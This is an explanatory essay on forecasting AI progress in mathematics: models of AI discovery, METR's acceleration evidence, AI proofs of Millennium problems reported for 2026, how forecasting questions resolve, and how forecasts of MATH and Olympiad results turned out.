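This suggests a possible limit. AI can draw on far more of the literature than any one person and can spend time on unlikely ideas, so it may do very well when the hints are short and then stall when they are long. Gowers still bets against a plateau. He thinks the limit would last even two years only if AI were, for some fundamental reason, much less efficient than people at exploring the possible hints. He saw no obvious sign of this in the model's written reasoning, though he acknowledged that each written step might hide a lot of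 further work. His bet also assumes that small models will keep catching up with what large ones could do a year earlier. Otherwise, solving lots of problems might cost too much.

He expected AI to soon solve many problems that people would struggle to dismiss as easier than they had looked. The Riemann proof six months later is the best evidence that he was right. Williams reports that Tao had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are "pretty sure" that a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Such a problem seems to come with many hints.

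Nobody has measured the list, though, and the length of the Lean code is a poor substitute. Routine calculations can fill millions of lines without any hints, and Claude later removed more than 99% of the code. Alpöge's months of work with Claude may also have supplied some of the hints.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty's model is about AI agents that improve algorithms, but they also apply it to Erdős problems. Each improvement still to be found is an apple, and its height is its difficulty. In its simplest form, the model assumes that:

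- apples are spread evenly between height 0 and height 1
- people can reach every apple, but agents can reach only those below a height λ, which is less than 1
- for each unit of spending, people find the apples within their reach at a rate r_H and agents at a rate r_A
- finding one apple doesn't make any other easier to find
- agents work on their own and don't make people faster

If people have spent x_H and agents x_A, then

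share of apples left = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the easier discoveries, which both can make. The second covers the harder ones, and no amount of spending on agents reduces it.

It pays to spend on agents first if λr_A is greater than r_H. The returns on agents then fall until another dollar spent on people would achieve just as much. This happens when

x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

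and all further money should go to people. The table gives an invented example in which agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people do (λ = 0.6, r_A = 1, r_H = 0.1). The switch then comes at 2.6 units of spending.

| Total spending | Apples left: people only | Apples left: agents only | Apples left: agents, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 62% | 62% |
| 2.6 | 77% | 44% | 44% |
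| 5 | 61% | 40% | 35% |
| 9.2 | 40% | 40% | 23% |
| 20 | 14% | 40% | 8% |

Agents are well ahead at first, but people catch up at about 9.2 units. Cunningham and Shetty use this crossing point to express an agent's ability as an amount of human work. On what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, they estimate that agents' ability on optimisation problems was equivalent to around a month of professional effort as of March 2026, although their introduction says about a week. Running the agent twice would not match two months of effort, because the first run has already found most of the easy improvements.

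A better model raises λ. In the example, an increase from 0.6 to 0.8 would let agents pick half of the apples that were out of reach, and then they would stall again. Each generation therefore brings a one-time advance followed by diminishing returns. Tao had earlier described a similar pattern, comparing AI tools to machines in a mountain range that can jump two metres, higher than any human. He said they had reached the tops of the lowest walls and that, with the next big advance in the models, "a few more will be breached". Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than this, because companies release models often and human discoveries bring new problems within reach.

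Their evidence comes mostly from AI research. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they improved training time by about 11%. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, Muon, a human invention, cut the time by 21%, while two AI contributions saved about 1% each. METR (2026) warned in July that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that successes are more likely to be reported.

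The stalls might also get shorter if agents help build their successors. Suppose each apple picked adds β to the next generation's reach, and the density of apples just above the present reach is f. Progress in the model is then self-sustaining if fβ is greater than 1. If fβ stays at 0.8, each gain leads to another 80% as large, and the gains total five times the first. If it stays at 1.2, each gain is 20% larger than the last.

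### Whether the mathematics of autumn 2026 fits

Some of the autumn's results do look like a new generation of models solving the problems within its reach. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August and had seen a "step change" in its performance. The model's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September. OpenAI's October release left more than 90% of its list of open problems unsolved.

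It is harder to tell which problems were easy. Leech and colleagues report that the model's apparent proofs include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI. That is 18%, twice the rate for the whole list, whereas the rate should have been lower if fame were a good guide to difficulty. OpenAI may have tried harder on famous problems, and an AI ranking of importance could be wrong, but the figures give no sign that famous problems are out of reach.

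The estimate of a month's work fits even less well, because mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for over 150 years. Either AI's reach grew enormously between March and November, or, as in the First Proof tests, the time humans spend on a problem is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. The model is consistent with both explanations, and with any other success by AI, because it defines a low apple as one that an agent can pick.

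If a model keeps solving more problems as it gets more computation, that could count against the claim that search has diminishing returns. To test this, researchers would have to give an unchanged model more and more computation on a fixed list of problems and count the solutions. The Navier–Stokes project can't serve as this test because OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

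That project also violated the assumption that finding one apple doesn't help with finding the next. OpenAI first gave its agents several problems, including a supposedly easier one about the Euler equations. When they solved it, OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents there from the other Millennium problems, and showed them the Euler solution. It also used Codex to collect and pass on the most useful insights from each group of agents. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their search this way, and say it's unclear whether accounting for this would change the paper's conclusions much. If one solution often leads to others, each stall should come later and be less complete.

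So the jumps are there, but better models have arrived too quickly for anyone to see whether a stall would have followed.

### Whether discovery has sped up

If AI makes new results easier to find, the total rate of discovery should rise. On 14 August 2026, METR published a test of this, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush. They used public records of discoveries over time to look for changes in slope, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. The test counts discoveries regardless of who made them, so it doesn't depend on companies' announcements, but it misses anything companies keep private. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

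Security flaws in software showed the sharpest rise:

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | 2026 figure runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August |

The counts probably exaggerate the growth in serious flaws. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 were low severity. The security firm VulnCheck found that reported flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while flaws that attackers had exploited rose by only 10%. But exploitation can lag behind discovery.

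METR found that mathematics had likely accelerated, but the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. AI had helped solve three problems from five well-known lists: the Jacobian conjecture and two of Ben Green's 100 open problems, one of them only in part. Solutions to Erdős problems also rose, but their dates are unreliable, and METR could not explain why the rise began in 2024.

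Jin and colleagues studied 32,944 mathematics preprints posted between March and 20 August. The share whose authors disclosed substantive mathematical help from AI grew from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. These papers dealt with 717 named open problems, and an AI reader labelled 510 of them as fully resolved, based on the authors' descriptions. These figures measure how fast mathematicians took up AI, but not how many of the problems they would have solved without it.

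METR's note also mentions "Anthropic's Riemann result", which in August raised the proportion of zeta zeros known to lie on the critical line. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months later. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. METR points out that such stories can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

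### Seven algorithm records

METR's third finding was that algorithms showed no clear acceleration. It followed seven records:

| Record | What it measures | Progress up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Regular since September 2025; five AI contributions |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier | AI cut the record by about 23% |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed piece of Wikipedia | None since October 2023 |
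| Gurobi | Speed of commercial optimisation software | 0.6% in 2025, after 13.1% in 2024 |
| MIPLIB | Best solutions to standard optimisation problems | Largest waves in 2019 and 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year, as before |
| Matrix multiplication | Best proven upper limit on the exponent ω | Down by 0.0024 since 2010 |

This fits poorly with the view of mathematical ability as optimisation. On that view, AI should have sped up these tasks before it sped up proofs, because a program can score every attempt at them, except for ω, where each record is a proof. TTT-Discover had cheaply set records on other problems in January. METR would have expected such methods to speed up progress significantly, and called it "somewhat of a puzzle" that they had not.

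METR offers four candidate explanations:

- **Spending.** People may have paid for far more searching in some fields than in others. In April, Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing security flaws.
- **Difficulty for language models.** Models may be less effective in some fields, relative to people, because of how developers trained them or because of the problems themselves.
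- **Disclosure.** Companies may be keeping their discoveries secret, especially ones that make AI training cheaper.
- **Data quality.** A real acceleration will look flatter in a field where discoveries are hard to track.

The last two explanations do little to explain Stockfish. It is open source, so its contributors publish their improvements, and a third party plays every new build 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine. Spending or difficulty is a more likely explanation. The apple-picking model is one version of the difficulty explanation. After people have tuned Stockfish for years, an agent may be able to find few of the remaining improvements. The model would also explain why Yuksekgonul and colleagues could set records on problems that had received less attention.

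By December, OpenAI's proof that ω is 9/4 had lowered one of the seven records from 2.3713 to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as all the improvements since 2010 combined. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from 26 October, also announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve 3SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle, is false. Both discoveries are about algorithms, but AI made them by proving theorems, so they add to the evidence of acceleration in mathematics and don't explain why scored tasks have lagged.

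### Famous lists in December

METR judged the evidence from lists of famous problems to be weak, and in August it was. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* counted Navier–Stokes among six still open. The November solution by Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster is stronger than OpenAI's, according to Williams, and needs no outside force. With the autumn's results added, the counts are:

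| List | Size | Solved by August | Solved by December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | 3, and half of Yang–Mills |
| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 5 | At least 7 |
| Hilbert's problems (1900), split into parts | 28 | 12 | At least 13 |

These count mathematical solutions, whether or not anyone receives a prize. The lists overlap, so the new entries come from only two complete solutions. The Riemann hypothesis is on all three lists and Navier–Stokes is on two. Even so, AI settled two and a half Millennium problems in under three months, with varying amounts of human help, after people had solved one in 26 years.

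The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, does not show this. METR counted 17 solutions, none of them credited to AI, and 13 of the 17 dated from 2010 or earlier.

### What the largest results cost

The known costs range from hundreds of dollars to millions.

| Result | Computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results, August | Not given | Under $2,000 each |
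| Euler equations, September | Nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours | Not given |
| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours, 130 billion tokens | "Millions of dollars" |
| Average October result | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Very roughly $100–$1,000 |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The low cost figures leave out failed attempts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI gave the price of its ten August successes, but not the number of problems on which it had spent $2,000 without success.

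The gap is easier to estimate for the October release. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the three-hour figure, which Leech and colleagues roughly converted into dollars. The model failed on about ten problems for every result it produced. If a failure costs as much as a success, the price per result rises to between $1,100 and $11,000, which is still cheap for research. The average also excludes at least one of the most important papers, on the zeros of the zeta function, which did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

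Navier–Stokes was far more expensive. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems in that project would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's costs may be quite different, since it used an unreleased model. The sum also excludes the 17 hours that GPT-6 Astra then spent writing and checking the Lean version.

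Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not said how much of Anthropic's computing power he used on the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters therefore can't use the year's most famous result to estimate how the computing power needed for a solution grows with the difficulty of the problem.

Suppose a problem resembles Navier–Stokes but needs three more correct choices, and the cost grows in proportion to the number of paths. The $6.5 million becomes $6.5 billion if each choice has ten plausible options, but about $176 million if each has three, which a large AI company could pay today.

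## How to word and score a prediction about mathematics

Nobody can mark the prediction "AI will soon do highly original mathematics" right or wrong. "Soon" has no end date, and mathematicians still disagree about how original the unit distance disproof was. To make the claim testable, a forecaster has to name an event, a date, a judge and a probability. The judge decides using written conditions called resolution criteria.

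### Turning a claim into a question

Suppose the forecaster is thinking of famous problems. Four Millennium Prize Problems are still at least partly open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and half of the Yang–Mills problem. The claim could then become this question:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system finds a proof or disproof that completes one of the four, and several independent programs accept a Lean version |
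| Originality | The key step appears in no earlier paper on the problem |
| Date | The proof is public by 31 December 2028 |
| Judge | A majority of three specialists, named today |
| Probability | 35% |

The forecaster reached 35% by multiplying a 70% chance that such a proof will appear in time by a 50% chance that, if it does, the judges will find it original. Without the originality clause, the forecast would be 70%. Recording the two estimates separately also helps people who disagree find out whether they disagree about AI or about the judges.

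### How published questions define success

For *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimate when an AI "operating independently" will have solved a Millennium problem and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal will have published the proof. Showing that the problem is undecidable, meaning the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute it, also counts.

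The question's date scale starts in 2030, and all earlier dates fall into a single bin. If the event happens in 2027, a forecaster who expected 2027 will get no more credit than one who expected 2029. This probably looked harmless when the question opened in October 2024.

Manifold is a prediction market, mostly in play money, where users trade shares and the price serves as a probability. Its question *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* defines independence in more detail. People may design, train and prompt the model, but they may not add new mathematical insights, and they may curate only public training data. The evidence must be a journal paper or an "officially accepted CMI submission", but the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) accepts no submissions, so only a journal paper can count.

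The deadline is less clear. A qualifying proof must become "publicly available" before 2030. If someone posts a proof in 2026 and a journal publishes it in 2031, a judge could reasonably count it or reject it.

Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, set up a Manifold market with a much longer list of problems. *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?* covers every problem on Clay's list, on the Open Problem Garden website or in Richard Guy's book *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory*. Its price was 76% in spring 2025, compared with 31% for the Millennium market that summer.

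Barnett's conditions are also much stricter about the published article. It must appear in a peer-reviewed journal that is listed in a standard index and has an impact factor of at least 1. It must explicitly credit the AI and explain why the AI's discovery was necessary, how it differed from earlier attempts and what it led to. The result must also go six months without being retracted or refuted.

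The most unusual condition is that the idea behind the proof must fit into 5,000 words and 2,000 mathematical symbols, and that a specialist given this summary a few years earlier could probably have finished the proof within a year. This is close to Gowers's suggestion of measuring a proof by the hints an expert would need. The condition rules out many brute-force searches, which contain no such idea, but it also rules out a proof that needs a hundred new ideas, which most mathematicians would consider a greater achievement.

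One trader put the chance that AI would solve an important conjecture at over 90%, but thought the chance of a "yes" might be as low as 40% because of the conditions on the article. Taken at face value, these figures imply that if AI succeeded, the article would have only about a 44% chance of meeting the conditions.

GPT-4 wrote the original criteria, which accepted only three elite journals. Barnett widened them after users asked why. The change was sensible, but the earliest traders had bet on a different question.

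The easiest of these conditions to meet comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of more than 300 experts. The panel estimated the chance that AI would at least substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by a given year, such as 2040. An automatic summary of the results shortened this to AI "solving" one, which would be much harder.

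### What the Clay Institute requires

Some forecasters might prefer to let the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize money, decide whether a problem has been solved. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians generally must accept it. Clay then decides whether the solution deserves detailed consideration. If it does, a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, examines it before Clay makes the final decision.

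This makes the prize a very slow indicator. If a journal published an AI proof on 1 January 2027, Clay could not award the prize before January 2029. For a prize before 2030, the paper would have to appear by the end of 2027. Clay awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, more than seven years after Grigori Perelman put his proof online in 2002, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). A forecaster could be certain that AI had solved a Millennium problem in 2026 and still give a Clay prize by the end of 2028 almost no chance.

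Credit is another difficulty. Clay can divide a prize among several solvers and include the author of earlier work that the solution crucially depends on. If it can't decide who deserves credit, it may award nothing. The rules refer to people throughout and have no provision for an AI solver. Clay's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules predate AI, according to a headline on the news tracker AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page.

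### Navier–Stokes: one problem, two versions

For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force such as gravity. The prize problem is about whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed at some point after a finite time.

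Most experts wanted to know what happens when the outside force, f, is zero. But Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem, written in 2000, also allows a solution that shows a blow-up under a smooth force (option C). OpenAI's September proof used this option (Howlett, 2026, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*). On 18 September, three mathematicians proved that the blow-up disappears if the force is removed, so OpenAI's method can't be extended to the version without a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago concluded that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but not the main problem about the equations.

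The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules follow the official problem description, so the use of an external force does not rule out a prize. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's announcement, described the problem as "apparently" settled and the evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". A forecasting question about whether fluids can blow up without an external force would have stayed open in September.

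It is harder to judge how independently the AI worked. Quanta Magazine describes the 10,000 agents as autonomous but also says OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. The approach also originated outside OpenAI. Buckmaster (2026) credits the ideas that made it possible to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blow-ups with outside forces. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI to extend that work to the Euler equations.

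In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher points out that the manuscript lists "OPENAI" as its only author, which doesn't distinguish the agents' work from the staff's. That could matter for Barnett's market, where the AI must have found the main breakthrough itself and the article must explain what the AI did.

The Millennium market's condition on training data could also be hard to apply. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. When Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions, he was told that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. OpenAI has denied any foul play. If private drafts did enter the training data, a judge would have to decide whether the proof still qualified.

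Buckmaster and Alpöge's own November result, which has no outside force, would also satisfy option C, because that option allows the force to be zero. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 79-page paper and about 600,000 lines of Lean code. The code assumes that a particular numerical profile exists. As of 21 November, the pair had released only a cryptographic hash of that profile, a short fingerprint that would let readers confirm later that nobody had altered the file.

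So Lean had publicly checked only a conditional statement, that the fluid blows up if the profile exists. A question that requires "a Lean proof" should also require that the proof contain no unproved assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms. Otherwise two judges could disagree about whether the same code counts.

### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

The official Yang–Mills problem requires a proof that the quantum theory exists mathematically and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass strictly above zero. OpenAI completed the first part in October. Clay considers only complete solutions, though its rules allow a small separate award for some counterexamples that force a problem to be reformulated. All the questions above require a solved problem, so OpenAI's result counts for none of them. A forecaster who wanted to give it credit would have needed a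 separate question about each part.

The solution to the Riemann hypothesis is complete, but its form doesn't fit the criteria. Alpöge released code but no paper, and a journal would presumably need something referees could read.

On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement that a proof had been found and formally verified a moment of "enormous historic significance". It expected the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The Institute acknowledged that formal checking was far less developed when it wrote the prize rules, but said the rules' principles still hold, including acceptance based on understanding. It announced no decision on a prize.

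Barnett's condition on length is also hard to apply here, because until people understand the proof, nobody can tell whether its main idea fits into 5,000 words, or whether it has one main idea at all. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, so it is doubtful that Claude's work counts as independent under the Metaculus and Millennium-market wordings.

### Where the questions stand in December 2026

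This table lists the answers that the wordings imply. The platforms make the official decisions, and on Manifold a market's creator normally resolves it.

| Question | Navier–Stokes, September | Navier–Stokes, November | Yang–Mills | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP: AI substantially assists | Yes | Yes, once the profile is public | No | Yes |
| Metaculus: independent AI, journal | Waits for a journal | Probably no; people worked on it throughout | No | Waits; independence doubtful |
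| Manifold: Millennium market | Waits; training data unclear | Probably no, for the same reason | No | Waits; human insights unclear |
| Manifold: Barnett's market | Waits; source of the main idea disputed | Waits; AI's share unclear | No | Waits; no short summary yet |
| Clay prize | December 2028 at the earliest | December 2028 at the earliest | No | December 2028 at the earliest |

Only the LEAP wording already gives a clear yes. AI plainly gave substantial help with the Riemann hypothesis, however much Alpöge contributed, and the wording doesn't require journal publication or a prize. The other three forecasting questions could still resolve yes, but for now their answers depend more on journals and authorship than on whether AI can solve a Millennium problem.

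The answer to another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), may depend on what "next" means. If a problem counts as solved when someone announces a correct proof, the next one after 2020 was Navier–Stokes. If it counts only when Clay accepts the proof, the next one could be the Riemann hypothesis, and a judge may give Alpöge more of the credit for that. The question closes at the end of 2029 but isn't due to be resolved until the end of 2034, which leaves time for a slow decision.

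### A wording error in the LEAP survey

Even a survey's organizers can misreport what they asked. LEAP gave its panel slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cancer cures on its own. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

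But the experts had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality, not the chance that each scenario would happen. The two numbers can differ, just as a candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

An expert could be 95% sure that 2030 will match the moderate scenario and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. This expert should answer 20% to LEAP's question, but might answer 3% if asked for the probability of the rapid scenario. Someone who thought the rapid scenario quite likely could also answer 20% if they expected most colleagues to disagree.

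Readers pointed out the problem in November 2025, and the Institute corrected its report and announcement. It now describes the 23% as the expected share of the panel, so the figure shouldn't be scored as a probability. Because the panel never answered the other version of the question, we don't know how far apart the two averages would have been.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns each probability into a number. Let p be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is

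(p − o)²

so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. That is ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. A perfect score is again 0, and worse forecasts get more negative numbers.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
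|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.81 | −2.30 |

If AI solves a problem by the deadline, a forecaster who gave it 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and one who gave it 60% gets 0.16. Their logarithmic scores are −2.30 and −0.51.

Both rules reward honesty. If a forecaster believes that the true probability is q but reports p, the Brier score they should expect is

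q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is to report p = q. Someone who believes 60% expects a score of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.33 if they exaggerate to 90%.

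The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Suppose an event happens that one person gave a 1% chance and another gave 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.61 and −6.91. A forecast of exactly 0% gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. A mathematician who says a machine will never prove a certain theorem would do well to say 1% instead, unless they are certain.

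A score also depends on the resolution criteria. Suppose AI solves an important conjecture, but the journal article doesn't describe its role as Barnett's market requires, so the market resolves no. A trader who gave a 90% chance because they expected AI to succeed gets a Brier score of 0.81, even though AI did succeed. A trader who read the conditions and gave 40% gets 0.16. Anyone who uses such scores to decide whom to trust about AI should first check why each question resolved as it did.

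Forecasts can be compared fairly only if they were made at the same time. It was much easier to give Navier–Stokes a high probability in early September 2026, when rumours of a solution were going around, than in 2020. Metaculus sets a "spot scoring time" for this purpose, which for its 2024 question was three days after the question opened.

### Calibration takes many events

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Manifold says its forecasts are within four percentage points of the true probability on average. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so a claim like this has to rest on large groups of questions with similar forecasts.

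One event can't establish whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because the observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had appeared a week after someone gave it a 20% chance, that forecast could still have been reasonable, since one in five events given a 20% chance should happen. A single result can still favour one forecaster over another. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 60% assigned it six times the probability of one who gave it 10%.

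Ten events are still too few for a precise test. If each has a 20% chance and they are independent, there is an 11% chance that none of them happens. Out of 100 such events, between 12 and 28 would usually happen. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to detect a forecaster whose 20% events really happen half the time, but not one whose 20% events happen 25% of the time.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. AI solved ten of Epoch AI's 49 open problems, so a forecaster who had given each problem a 20% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated without having any idea which ones AI would solve. That forecaster's average Brier score would have been 0.16. Someone who had given 90% to the ten that AI solved and 5% to the rest would have averaged 0.004.

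The outcomes of questions about AI mathematics are also strongly correlated. The Navier–Stokes, Riemann and VP ≠ VNP results all came in the same autumn, from models built by two companies. A forecaster who underestimated those models would probably have been wrong about all three. The average of ten outcomes with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 is as uncertain as the average of fewer than two independent outcomes.

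## How forecasts of mathematics test scores turned out

Forecasts of test scores are easy to settle by looking up the best published score on the closing date. This doesn't require waiting for a journal or dividing the credit between a person and a machine. Forecasters have answered such questions since 2021 and have usually guessed too low, though in some years they came very close.

### The MATH dataset

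Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley released MATH, a collection of competition problems with short answers. In August 2021 the best model got 6.9% of them right. Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people estimated what the best score would be on 30 June in each of the next four years.

| Date | Forecast in August 2021 | Best score |
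|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |

The first forecast was almost 38 points too low because of one model, Minerva. Google published its score of 50.3% on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been slightly too optimistic.

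Bad luck with the date doesn't explain the error in the later forecasts. Low pay might explain some of it, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, and the group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% even in 2026.

Forecasts for the next year were much more accurate. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored forecasts made in the summer of 2022 for June 2023. The result, 69.6%, was slightly lower than Steinhardt had expected, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. Metaculus users had expected a slightly higher score than he did. The Hypermind forecasters, who had missed badly in 2022, gave a narrow range that contained the result. By then all the forecasters knew about Minerva and could start from its score of 50%.

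Steinhardt had also listed where he expected the improvement to come from. Most of those sources contributed, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

The 94.8% in the table is the outcome of a Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which closed at the start of 2025. The community's forecast was 95%. Users could revise their forecasts until closing day, so this doesn't show that they expected such a score in 2021.

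### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting mostly geopolitical questions. Participants argued with one another and could revise their forecasts.

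Two of the questions were about mathematics. In their first forecasts of the 2024 MATH score, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile at only 55%. They had not taken Minerva into account, according to Steinhardt, and later raised their forecasts. The AI experts' final median was 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts assigned a probability of 21.4% to the actual outcome and the superforecasters assigned 9.3%.

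Both groups did worse on the Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. As single forecasts, these would get Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had discussed the same event in November 2021. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their probabilities that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

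Christiano proposed measuring the result in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. An AI won gold in 2025, so Yudkowsky gained the bit, and according to a later comment on the post, Christiano confirmed the result. Both had thought gold unlikely, and their Brier scores are 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. Traders in a Manifold market that a reader opened on the question were more optimistic. One wrote of betting the price down from 58% to 40%, and even a 40% forecast would have scored better than Yudkowsky's or Christiano's.

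Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. He thought gold was more likely because an AI would have four chances at it, and one year's problems might happen to suit machines. Something like this happened in 2025. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of that year's six were rated 25 or less, which had happened only once before since 2000. Google's and OpenAI's models solved those five, but neither even found the right answer to the sixth, which was rated 50.

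AI had already solved harder problems than those five. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof solved one with a difficulty rating of 40, although it solved only four of that year's six problems. Epoch AI therefore thought the gold medals were evidence of greater reliability more than of any new ability. Each model had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap. OpenAI said in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that its model also followed the contestants' rules, working in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access.

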